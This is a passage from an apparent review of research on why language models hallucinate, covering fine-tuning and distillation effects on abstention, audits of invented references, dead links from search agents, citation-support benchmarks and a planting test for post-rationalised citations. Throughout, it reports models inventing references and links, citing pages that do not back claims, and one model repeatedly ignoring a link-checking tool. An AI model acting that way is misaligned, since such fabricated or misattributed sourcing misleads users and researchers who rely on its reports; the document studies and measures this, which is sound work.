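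- The shuffled student saw as many "I don't know" labels as the matched student, but placed at random.

On familiar questions, the always-answer and matched students were mostly right. As questions became less familiar, the always-answer student gave more wrong answers, while the matched student said "I don't know" more often. The shuffled student's behaviour did not change with familiarity, and it was as likely to abstain on questions it could have answered as on those it could not.

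This is probably the clearest separation of form and substance in the literature on fine-tuning. The matched and shuffled students saw "I don't know" equally often, so their training sets would look equally humble to anyone counting admissions of ignorance. But when the shuffled student says "I don't know", the user learns nothing about what it knows. Imitation fine-tuning falls between these two cases, because the labels follow the gaps in the teacher's knowledge, which are neither the same as the student's nor random. The usefulness of the copied abstentions should therefore depend on how much the two models' gaps overlap.

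Kang and colleagues found the same kind of default with reinforcement learning, which Goldberg had proposed as the cure. They gave a model +2 for a correct letter, −3 for a wrong one and −3 for abstaining. A random guess among four letters then scores −1.75 on average, which is better than abstaining, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining scored 0 instead, the model abstained on them. Answering then scores better on average than abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds 60%. Goldberg had suggested rewards roughly like these and warned that they would be hard to get right. So reinforcement learning can also teach guessing if it penalizes abstaining as much as a wrong answer.

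### A thousand questions

In an invented example, a teacher model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and responds "I don't know" to the other 100. The student model that copies it has the knowledge to answer only 500, all of which the teacher also answers. The teacher therefore answers 400 of the 500 questions that are unfamiliar to the student. The student can't distinguish those 400 from the other 100, so it learns to guess on 80% of similar unfamiliar questions.

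| | Right | Wrong | Abstains | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher that knows 900 | 900 | 0 | 100 | 100% |
| Student copying that teacher | 500 | 400 | 100 | 56% |
| Student copying a teacher that knows all 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0 | 50% |
| Student with labels matched to its own knowledge | 500 | 0 | 500 | 100% |

The student abstains exactly as often as the teacher and sounds the same when it answers, but the teacher was always right and only 56% of the student's answers are correct. A better-informed teacher makes the student guess more, because it provides fewer examples of abstention. If the student also knew some things that the teacher did not, it would make Goldberg's second error, abstaining on questions it could answer. For example, if the teacher abstained on 50 of the 500 questions the student knew, the student would learn to abstain on about a tenth of the questions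 it could answer.

For simplicity, the example assumes that every guess is wrong, that the student can tell perfectly whether a question is familiar, and that the student samples responses in proportion to their probability. A student that always wrote the most likely next word might instead abstain on every unfamiliar question if "I don't know" was more common than any single answer, or never abstain if most of the teacher's answers opened with the same words. Its behavior would then depend on the wording of the teacher's answers as much as on how often the teacher abstained.

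### What unfamiliar facts do to familiar ones

The commenter who thought fine-tuning might add the missing fact was partly right. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly a model learns new facts and what happens to those it had already learned. They first sorted questions about people, places and works by how well Google's PaLM 2-S base model could answer them. For each question, they wrote ten prompts with different worked examples. They took the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples from each prompt, giving 170 answers per question.

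| Category | Base model's answers | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Likeliest answer always correct | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | Likeliest answer sometimes correct | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | Correct only in random samples | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | Never correct | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

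Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of Unknown examples, for up to 50 passes through the data. The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the rest. As it learned them, its accuracy on new test questions fell, and a simple regression described the relationship well:

$$\text{Accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

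$N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of Known and Unknown training examples that the model has learned to answer correctly, and $|D|$ is the size of the dataset. If half the data is Unknown, the equation predicts that learning all of it will lower accuracy by about 4.2 percentage points. When a model was trained on such a dataset, its accuracy fell from 43.0% at its best to 38.8% at the end of training. The drop was much larger when all the data was Unknown. Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions, which the base model had always answered correctly, fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% at the end.

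Accuracy also fell on types of question that were not in the training data, although the coefficients were smaller, at +3.2 and −3.0. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning a general habit of answering without a basis.

Most of the harm, however, came late in training. Accuracy peaked after five to ten passes, when the model had learned most of the known examples but only a few of the Unknown ones. If training stopped there, removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference. This limits Schulman's version of the argument, because an answer the student couldn't have known does little harm just by being in the dataset, and a developer who stops training early may lose little accuracy.

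But early stopping does not teach a model to abstain. In this experiment, the early-stopped model still answered every question, and got 57% of them wrong, because its training data had given it no other way to respond. Gekhman and colleagues measured how much existing knowledge a model loses, while the thousand-question example concerns questions whose answers the student never knew. A model can learn to answer every question confidently long before it has memorised the answer to any particular unfamiliar one.

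### Guessing or forgetting?

*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that shares an author with the original study, makes this distinction more important. It reproduced the decline on open models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. In the smallest of these, accuracy on known facts held out of training peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

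Kaplan and colleagues then tested whether the cause was a learned habit of answering or interference between similar facts. They invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had names built from real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model knew nothing about either set, so if it was learning to answer without knowing, both should do similar harm. It learned both sets completely, but training on a million name-like places cut its accuracy on known facts by up to 39 points, compared with at most 4 for a million identifiers. With 10,000 places, making the identifiers gradually more name-like increased the drop in accuracy from 2.1 points to 3.8, 7.2 and then 10.3.

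So when a model that has learned about Bergadena puts Milan in Greece, the new fact has most likely disturbed a similar old one. This counts against the 2024 interpretation of the same decline. It is weaker evidence against Gao, Schulman and Goldberg, because Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model used to answer the question correctly. Their test can't show how a model responds to a question it never could answer. A model might also learn to guess about strings beginning with "Loc_" without extending the habit to ordinary city names.

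Other work describes failures between forgetting and guessing. *PRISM* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Ghosal and colleagues in which fine-tuning on poorly stored facts could suppress subject-specific cues, so that the model gave a generic, plausible answer even when it had stored the right one. *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026) examined questions that students answered correctly before distillation but incorrectly afterwards. On knowledge questions, it attributes many of the errors to overconfidence passed on by the teacher. One sign of this was that one of 16 attempts was often right even though the majority answer was wrong. This diagnosis is based on reading the students' outputs, so it is more tentative than the findings of the controlled experiments.

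This distinction affects the choice of remedy. Kaplan and colleagues reduced the 15-point loss to about 2 points by penalising the model for drifting from the predictions of an earlier version of itself, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On 15,000 examples from Alpaca's instruction data, the same penalty reduced the loss from 7.4 points to 1.7. The penalty protects what the student already knows, but it wouldn't stop the student in the example from answering 400 questions it knew nothing about.

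### Copying another model's abstentions

If the knowledge-gap argument is right, a student trained on another model's abstentions should abstain in the wrong places. Few studies test this directly. The shuffled student shows the effect of badly placed labels, but those labels were placed at random, not based on what another model didn't know. *Do I Really Know?* (Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem with VeriFY, a method that teaches a model to test its own answers. The model answers a question, answers a related checking question, uses that result to answer the original question again, and abstains if its two answers to the original question disagree. These answers come from the model being fine-tuned, so that the abstentions reflect its own uncertainty. This design is consistent with the knowledge-gap argument but doesn't test it.

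Gekhman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Lin and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one model on text from a pre-trained model and another on text from a version with access to retrieved documents. The model trained on the better-informed teacher's text was less factual, as Gao's argument would predict.

In *What the Abstention Option Measures*, Rath (2026) measured how many of a small model's refusals remain after distillation. The questions described two people without saying which of them fitted a stereotype, so the right choice was "unknown". Gemma-2-2B chose it 77% of the time before training. After training on answers from the larger Gemma-2-9B, it named one of the two people on 10% to 15% of the questions it had previously declined. After training on human-written answers to the same prompts, it did so on 6% to 10% of them. The difference is only a few points, and it disappeared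 in a model whose refusals were unstable before training. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from fine-tuning in general, perhaps because the training answers contained almost no refusals.

A student can learn from its teacher when to abstain if the reason to abstain is in the prompt. In *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026), students learned to answer from a passage and to abstain if the passage didn't support an answer. They correctly abstained on 71.6% of the unanswerable questions in one model family and 73.0% in another, more often than either of their two teachers. *Smoothing Out Hallucinations* (2025) found that, when summarizing news articles, students trained on a teacher's probabilities mostly made fewer unsupported statements than students trained on fixed target texts. In both studies, the students could read what the teacher had read, so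 they didn't have to guess at hidden information.

### Filtering and relabelling

Goldberg thought supervised training could not properly teach a model to abstain because developers don't know what the model knows. Sampling the model's answers gives developers a usable estimate, which they can apply in two ways.

Developers can filter out unfamiliar examples. *PRISM* describes NOVA, a method for filtering instruction data this way, and according to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta's Llama 3 developers also tried to keep their fine-tuning data consistent with what the models had already learned. Filtering prevents the late loss of accuracy, but it also removes the examples that could have taught the model to say "I don't know".

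Or they can relabel the unfamiliar examples with an abstention. Gekhman and colleagues tried this on the dataset that was half Unknown. The early-stopped model then answered 58.7% of the test questions, and 61.8% of those answers were right. As a share of all questions, wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%. With relabelling, accuracy on the answered questions stayed the same through the rest of training.

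In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a training set this way for Llama-2-7b-chat. They sampled ten answers to each question and counted it as known only if all ten were correct. They labeled each known question with one of the model's own correct answers and the rest with a fixed refusal. The trained model either answered correctly or rightly declined on up to 79% of test questions. Supervised training made it refuse too often, but training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses partly corrected this.

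Altinisik and colleagues trained several models to abstain on questions each had previously got wrong, and measured how many right answers were lost. Gemma-2-9B's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 22.0% to 6.9%, and its right answers from 77.0% to 64.3%. Qwen2.5-3B's wrong answers fell from 40.5% to 5.7%, and its right answers from 55.5% to 33.5%. A version of VeriFY gave a better trade-off, with 74.3% right and 9.7% wrong for Gemma-2-9B. It keeps the model's false answers in the training text so that the model learns how to respond to them, but excludes them from the loss so that it doesn't learn to write them.

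Even correctly placed refusals can teach a model the wrong rule. Rath added correct multiple-choice refusals to the training data of SmolLM2-1.7B, at 1% to 7% of the total. The resulting models chose "Cannot be determined" 63% to 95% of the time on science questions that all had answers, compared with 14% before training. Without that option, most answered about as accurately as before. They had learned to choose an abstention option when one was available. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) describes the same two risks for abstention training in general, that models may refuse too much or continue to hallucinate.

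Relabelling is harder for long answers, such as biographies, which may mix facts the model knows with facts it doesn't. For these, Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning with a reward model that estimated whether statements were true. They built two reward models from Llama 2 7B, training one on text from GPT-3.5 and the other on Llama's own text. GPT-3.5's text contained true statements that Llama could not verify, and the reward model trained on it scored unfamiliar statements too highly. Llama's text was more often false on unfamiliar subjects, which made the reward model trained on it more cautious. On average, 53% of the facts in a biography were true with the reward model trained on GPT-3.5's text, and 64% with the one trained on Llama's. For summaries of films and books, the figures were 54% and 80%.

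## How often do models cite sources that do not exist?

A model that guesses at dates and names it doesn't know should guess at references too, and these guesses are easy to catch because a cited paper either exists or it doesn't. Models invent references at very different rates depending on whether they work from memory or search the web, so the two cases need separate figures. Most of the figures come from commercial models with mixed training, so they show that models can produce realistic citations without real sources, but they don't isolate the effect of imitation.

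### Citing from memory

In *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had two versions of ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics, then looked up all 636 works cited in the reviews. GPT-3.5 had invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 had invented 18%.

Three audits from 2026 tested many more models, all or mostly without web search. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models write lists of 10, 20 or 30 references in each of 40 fields of computer science, which produced about 332,000 usable references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) questioned ten models about 101 topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical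 passages and asked the models to supply it.

| Audit | Task | Lowest share invented | Highest share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | Write a short literature review | 18% (GPT-4) | 55% (GPT-3.5) |
| Xu and colleagues | List a fixed number of references in a field | 14% (DeepSeek-Chat-V3.1) | 95% (Hunyuan-A13B) |
| Naser | Name at least eight papers on a topic, or pick five from a list | 11% (GPT-5-mini) | 57% (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
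| Topaz and colleagues | Supply one missing reference | 10% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 98% (Ministral 3B) |

Differences between the tasks explain some of the spread in rates. Xu and colleagues' prompt demanded an exact number of references and ruled out an empty list, an apology or any other text, so a model that could produce only some of them accurately had no permitted way to give a shorter list. They describe their rates as a controlled baseline, not an estimate of the rates in ordinary use.

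Naser's rates could be too high or too low. Naser scored each reference against database records, mostly on the words in its title, and counted it as invented if it scored below 80 out of 100. But 58% of these "invented" references scored between 65 and 79, and when a model with web search checked 75 references from that band, it found that 71 were real. Counting every reference in that band as real lowers the range to between 9% and 24%. The rates could also be too low because the totals appear to include references that the models picked from lists of real papers. When the models had to recall papers unaided, the rates were 74% for recent work and 55% for foundational work, compared with 42% overall.

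Topaz and colleagues counted refusals separately. Only two of the 26 models refused often. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, refused in 52.1% of its responses. That gave it the lowest overall rate of invention, but it invented 21.3% of the references it supplied. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never refused, invented about 13%. Opus's refusals may have prevented many invented references, but they did not make its remaining answers more reliable than Sonnet's.

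The audits agree more closely on when models invent references. In Xu and colleagues' data, the invented share rose from 28% of references dated 2000 to 99% of those dated 2025. Some of the latest papers appeared after the models' training data ended, but the rise began long before that. All ten models Naser tested invented more when asked for recent work than for foundational work. The rate also varies by topic. Averaged over the models Xu and colleagues tested, it ranged from 29% in computational linguistics to 80% in digital libraries. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon and colleagues had GPT-4o write reviews on three psychiatric conditions. It invented 6% of its references on major depression, but 28% to 29% on binge eating and body dysmorphic disorder, which have been studied less. These results match the knowledge-gap argument's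 prediction that models guess more where their training data has less coverage.

Larger models usually do better. For every developer with models of several sizes in Topaz and colleagues' audit, the smallest model named the fewest verifiable papers. Newer models often do better too, but not always. By Naser's stricter count, OpenAI's rate fell from 45% for GPT-4o-mini to 11% for GPT-5-mini, while Anthropic's rose from 49% for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 57% for Haiku 4.5. The five models in Topaz and colleagues' audit released in 2026 invented papers 35% of the time, compared with 55% for all 26. None of these audits covers a model released after May 2026.

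### Why an invented reference looks right

One paper at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, cited an article by Alex Brown and James Wilson on adaptive watermarking for source code, supposedly published in the *Journal of Software Engineering* in 2023. Xu and colleagues searched the major databases and found no such article. They took the generic author names and plausible journal title as clear signs that a language model had made it up.

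References are easy to imitate because some of their parts recur far more often than others. Leading journals and prominent researchers appear in many of a field's references, so a model has many chances to learn their names. But a particular title may appear next to its authors in only a few texts, and the digits of a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to a paper, are hard to infer from anything else. A model that doesn't know a suitable paper can therefore still produce the right layout, a real journal and a typical author, then make up a title from words common in the field. This resembles the "blind guess" that Kang and colleagues found on unfamiliar questions, except that the topic guides the guess.

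The errors fit this explanation. Every reference that Walters and Wilder collected followed American Psychological Association style, and only 2% of the invented articles named an invented journal. The invented references had the same formatting slips as the real ones, mainly too many capital letters in titles. GPT-3.5 attached a link, which might reassure a reader, to 18% of its invented references but only 5% of its real ones.

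Models also get details wrong when they cite real papers. When a model gave Topaz and colleagues a real title with a working identifier, the journal was correct 97% of the time and the year 96%, but the author list only 52%. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the model had made up the others. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified real papers about equally often, but Opus named the authors correctly in 79% of those references and Sonnet in 29%. Models gave other real titles the identifiers of unrelated papers, including one on orthodontics.

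Models also seem to make up a new reference each time. Fifty of Topaz and colleagues' passages contained an invented reference when published, and the models almost never reproduced it. When Naser ran each prompt three times, references that a model gave only once matched a real paper 29% of the time, compared with 89% for those it gave at least twice. This is what we would expect from Gao's account of sampling from a model's own prior. It also means that users without a database can repeat a prompt as an easy check on its references.

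Invented references also differ slightly from real ones in form. Naser trained a classifier on the text of the references alone. Given one real and one invented reference, it would rate the invented one as more suspect about 88% of the time. One clue, which few readers would notice in a single entry, was that "et al." appeared in 22% of real references but only 5% of invented ones.

### Do distilled students invent more?

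*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) comes closest to comparing students with their own base models. It tested two Qwen2.5 models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on output from its stronger R1 model, alongside Alibaba's instruction-tuned versions of the same sizes. When asked for 15 references at a time, the distilled 14-billion-parameter model had a total accuracy of 0.4%, well below Alibaba's version. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model was less accurate than Alibaba's on every part of the reference, with the largest gap on the DOI.

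Copying a stronger model did not make these student models better at citing, and may have made them worse. But their sibling models had different post-training, so any decline could have other causes, such as forgetting during fine-tuning. The comparison also leaves out the teacher, R1. It invented 34% of its references in Topaz and colleagues' audit, but that was a different task.

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* also found that instruction tuning had a negligible effect on every part of the reference. If that holds more widely, most fabrication starts with gaps in the base model's knowledge, and ordinary fine-tuning neither fills those gaps nor trains the model to stop instead of inventing details.

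### Searching the web

AI systems still appear to invent some references even when they can search the web and copy real ones. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch checked about 23,000 web addresses that ten systems had cited in answer to 100 research questions. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links were dead. The researchers counted a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy to show that the page had once existed. By this test, each system had invented between 3.0% and 13.3% of its links.

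Eight of the systems ran a single search before answering, and together they invented 4.8% of their links. The other two were deep research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, and together they invented 10.7%. The higher rate comes from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent, which supplied nearly three-quarters of the agents' links and invented 13.3% of its own. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight single-search systems.

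None of the dead links from four of OpenAI's search models had an archived copy. A system that takes its links from a search index should occasionally cite a page that has since disappeared, as the Claude models did. These four were therefore probably generating some addresses from memory, although each had fewer than 40 dead links to judge by.

The archive test can overcount or undercount invented links. The Wayback Machine doesn't hold every page, so a real page that vanished before anyone archived it counts as invented. So does an address with one wrong character, even if the system had read the page at the correct address. But some websites return a working page for any address, which makes an invented link look real. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch call their rates conservative lower bounds, but the gaps in the archive could make them too high, so it is safer to treat 3% to 13% as an estimate.

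Models can remove most dead links from their answers when they have a tool to check them. The same researchers gave three models a tool called urlhealth, which reports whether a link works and whether the archive has a copy, and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures leave out the 10% to 20% of links that the tool couldn't classify, often because a site blocks automated visitors. The researchers used a real browser to open a sample of such links from an earlier run and found that 11% were dead. At that rate, the unclassified links would add one or two percentage points to the share of dead links. A separate breakdown lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as probably invented, which seems inconsistent with the 0.6% figure.

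The urlhealth tool helps only if the model acts on the results. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model, called the tool as instructed but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, for up to 14 rounds. In its final answers, 7.5% of the links were still not live.

Even with search, models also make many errors in the details of real papers. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three search-enabled models the titles and authors of 931 real papers and asked for complete bibliographic entries. Only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct, and the accuracy of individual fields was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models still relied heavily on memory. Recent papers are also harder to find online, so memory may not explain the whole difference. After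 the models revised their entries against records from a bibliographic database, 78.3% were entirely correct.

Search probably explains much of why studies disagree about how often GPT-5 invents references. Without search, it invented 43% of its references in Xu and colleagues' test. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* used the default version of the ChatGPT app on questions from orthopaedic guidelines and found that 195 of 2,736 references (7%) were invented. Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, could not get ChatGPT 5 to invent a whole reference, though its references consistently had extra words, wrong authors and invalid DOIs. The app can search the web, but the studies also used different prompts. Xu and colleagues also tried an "online" setting, which made little difference on average, but they turned it on through a third-party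 service that may not have activated the vendors' own search tools.

### Invented references in published papers

Some authors paste these references into their papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this happens by examining 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles. They searched for each reference's title in two large bibliographic databases and then, if necessary, in Google Scholar.

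A title with no match isn't necessarily invented, because databases miss obscure works and software garbles some references. But such failures also occurred before chatbots, at a rate that stayed fairly stable until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues treated that rate as background error and counted only the excess. In simplified form, the number of invented references in month $t$ is

$$N_t = (u_t - u_0)\,R_t$$

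where $u_t$ is the share of references without a match, $u_0$ is the background share and $R_t$ is the number of references. For example, if the unmatched share rose from 1.0% to 1.4%, then 100,000 new references would include about 400 invented ones, though the method couldn't identify which.

By August 2025, the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in the social sciences, law and the humanities. That amounts to about 12,700 invented references a month. Zhao and colleagues estimated a total of 146,932 for the year by assuming that the trend continued to December. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they examined a 10% sample.

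The subtraction assumes that background error would have stayed constant without chatbots. It might have risen anyway, because new papers cite new work that databases may not have indexed yet. But papers whose wording suggested AI assistance also had more unmatched references, which a delay in indexing would not easily explain. Smaller audits also found increases. In the proceedings of four computing conferences, Bienz and colleagues found no untraceable references in 2021 and 38 in 2025. *Hallucination Detector* (2026) cites an audit of 2.5 million biomedical papers in which the share with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

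The background rate matters because people and ordinary software also spread false references. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title for a well-known paper, AugMix, in 16 conference papers. They concluded that the error probably came from the "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions. In their survey of 94 researchers, 41.5% admitted copying reference entries without checking them.

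Editorial checks catch only a minority of invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv get past its moderators. They also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references, and 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published journal versions.

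## When the source exists, does it support the claim, and did the model use it?

Checking whether a source supports a claim requires reading it, and checking whether the model used it requires an experiment. Researchers have mostly left the reading to automated judges, whose verdicts vary a lot, and have run the experiments on only a few models. Nearly all the systems studied were trained with a mix of methods, so we can't tell from these results how much imitation contributes to unsupported or unused citations.

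### Working links that don't back the claim

For *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues had 14 models search the web and write cited reports, using 130 questions from two existing benchmarks. A program split each report into sentences, matched them with their citations, and tested whether each link opened. A language model judged whether the cited page covered the same topic as the sentence, and whether the page supported the sentence's specific facts, figures and dates.

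For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the share of pages that supported the sentence citing them ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4's links almost never failed and 94% of its pages were on topic, yet only 48% supported the sentence. A reader who clicked on a few links and skimmed the pages would find little wrong with such a report. Relevance is also a poor guide to which model to trust. Claude Opus 4.6 had fewer on-topic pages than GPT-5.4, at 84%, but more that supported the sentence, at 54%.

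The researchers then capped the number of tool calls (searches and similar actions) that two of the models could make and measured how often the cited page supported the claim.

| Maximum tool calls | 2 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 46% | 43% | 38% | 36% | 37% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 74% | 69% | 61% | 62% | 59% | 58% |

Over the same range, at least 92% of links worked and at least 92% of pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues suggest that a model with more passages to combine is more likely to mix up facts or attribute a fact to the wrong source.

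The table looks more precise than it is. The study doesn't give the number of citations at each tool-call cap, but the figures for two calls could come from as few as 14 citations for GPT-5.4 and five for Claude Opus 4.6. In the main benchmark, where the frontier models made between 73 and 211 tool calls, GPT-5.4 scored 48%, higher than at any cap above two. Its 17% at 150 calls may be partly due to chance. Claude's decline is smaller but steadier. The main benchmark may also have used fewer than 130 questions. One model produced a cited report on 83.3% of questions and another on 96.7%. These percentages are possible with 30 questions but not with 130.

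The scoring was also strict. A citation failed if the page contradicted the claim, didn't mention it or left the judge uncertain, so a support rate of 48% doesn't mean that 52% of the claims were false. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to every preceding uncited sentence. Suppose a model writes "The bridge opened in 1931. It replaced a ferry. It carries 20,000 cars a day [3]." If the third source gives only the traffic figure, the passage gets two failures and one success, although the marker may apply only to the last sentence.

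Long pages could cause more false failures. The judge received only the first 5,000 characters of a page, perhaps 800 words, for deciding whether the page was on topic. The researchers don't say whether the same limit applied to the test of support. If it did, a fact further down the page would have counted as missing. The researchers adjusted the judge after reviewing 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand, but they don't report how often its verdicts matched those of people.

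Some of these problems could get worse as a model searches more. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) points out that checking citations one at a time understates support when a claim draws on several sources, because no single page covers all of it. A model that has read 50 pages has more chances to make such claims than one that has read two. Part of the measured decline could therefore come from a change in how the models write.

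More searching can also improve a report even if its individual citations get worse. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of practical research tasks, systems that took more steps usually earned higher overall scores, with a rank correlation of 0.76 across 12 systems. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 86 steps and scored 63%, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11 and scored 37%. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the correlation doesn't show that searching caused the difference in scores.

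### Why other benchmarks find more support

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported much higher rates of supported citations on 100 research tasks, some of which Onweller and colleagues later reused. The cited page backed the claim for 78% of citations from OpenAI's deep research agent, 81% from Gemini's, 84% from Grok's and 90% from Perplexity's. Ten of the 12 models with ordinary web search scored between 74% and 94%, and the other two, both Perplexity reasoning models, scored 39% and 49%.

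Search depth might explain part of the difference. Du and colleagues limited search models to five searches where the limit was adjustable. In the later study, both models scored close to 80% when limited to two tool calls. But the five-search limit didn't apply to the deep research agents. Gemini's agent averaged 111 supported citations per task and scored 81%, so a long, heavily cited report doesn't have to score badly under this method.

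The scoring probably matters more. Du and colleagues had a language model extract each statement with its link, merge repeated statements and check the rest against the text of the linked pages. They calculated the support rate for each task and averaged the rates, so a report with five citations counted as much as one with 150. They tested the judge on 100 statement-page pairs, and it agreed with people on 96% of the pairs they called supported and 92% of those they called unsupported.

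A third audit scored some of the same products very differently. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou et al., 2025) tested nine public systems on 303 questions and reported citation accuracy of roughly 40% to 80%. Perplexity's deep research agent scored 58% and Gemini's 50%, both more than 30 points below their scores a few months earlier. OpenAI's scored 79%, almost the same as before, though it now ran on GPT-5. The products may have changed, and more than half the questions were about public controversies, often worded with a slant, such as why alternative energy can't replace fossil fuels.

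The judge in *DeepTRACE* also matched people less closely, with a correlation of 0.62 on 100 examples. The paper's results for Perplexity's agent are hard to reconcile, because 97.5% of the agent's relevant statements had no support in any listed source, yet 58% of its citations were accurate. Both figures can be right only if most of the accurate citations belonged to statements that the judge had classed as irrelevant. More usefully, the paper found that systems often cited the wrong page when their own list of sources contained one that supported the claim.

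*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) found that, on the same set of outputs, the share of citations judged unsupported rose from about 3% with a lenient automated checker to between 14% and 18% with a strict one. Strict checkers rejected many good citations, and on a test set labelled by people they recognised only a quarter of the supported claims. The checkers largely agreed about which citations were good, but when one flagged a citation as unsupported, another called it supported 60% to 80% of the time.

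Human and automated judges sometimes disagree about whether a page can be opened. In an audit of 65 legal claims for *L-MARS* (2025), a human annotator could not open 15 of the 20 pages that the automated judge had reached, and the judge had marked as unreachable 10 of the 15 pages that the annotator could open. Onweller and colleagues scored dead and blocked links in a separate test. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues excluded the roughly 15% of links that they couldn't read, which also removes invented links from the calculation. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch point out that a support rate will overstate how reliable the citations are if it assumes that the cited pages exist.

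Support rates from different studies are therefore not comparable, and nobody can yet give a single figure for how often AI citations support their claims. Comparisons within a study are safer, because the same judge scores every system. Even under the favourable scoring in *DeepResearch Bench*, about one in five citations from OpenAI's and Gemini's agents did not support their claims, so readers need to check any claim that matters.

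### The planting test

A citation can pass all these checks and still give a false account of where the answer came from. In December 2024, Wallat and colleagues published a test for this problem, which is known as post-rationalisation. Khan and Bhuyan later repeated the test on smaller models. They planted words in a passage, asked the question again, found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original one, and checked whether it now cited the altered passage. In the Joker example, they added only "Heath Ledger plays the" to a cartoon plot summary, and the citation moved there from an article on Ledger. The summary still didn't say which film Ledger was in, so a model that read for meaning would have had no reason to switch.

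Wallat and colleagues ran the test on Command R+, a large model that Cohere had trained specifically to give answers with citations. They planted phrases from its answers in three kinds of passage. The model cited the planted passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These percentages cover only the cases where the second answer repeated the original phrase, about two-thirds of the total.

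Khan and Bhuyan added a control that the original lacked. Some models might cite the altered passage even without the planted words, so they subtract that rate:

$$\text{Attributable rate} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{not planted})$$

The second term is zero by design for a relevant passage that the model hadn't cited. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, and because the model always picked its most likely next token, it gave the original answer again. For random passages, the researchers had to measure the control rate, which was only 0.2%.

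The control matters most for passages that the model already cited for another sentence. On Natural Questions (the benchmark of factual questions used in the 2023 imitation study), the rate is 58 out of 69, or 84%, if the experimenter counts any citation of the planted passage. This doesn't show severe post-rationalisation, because the experimenter chose passages that the model was already citing, so the rate without the planted words is 69 out of 69. If the experimenter counts only citations for the sentence in question, the rate is 13%.

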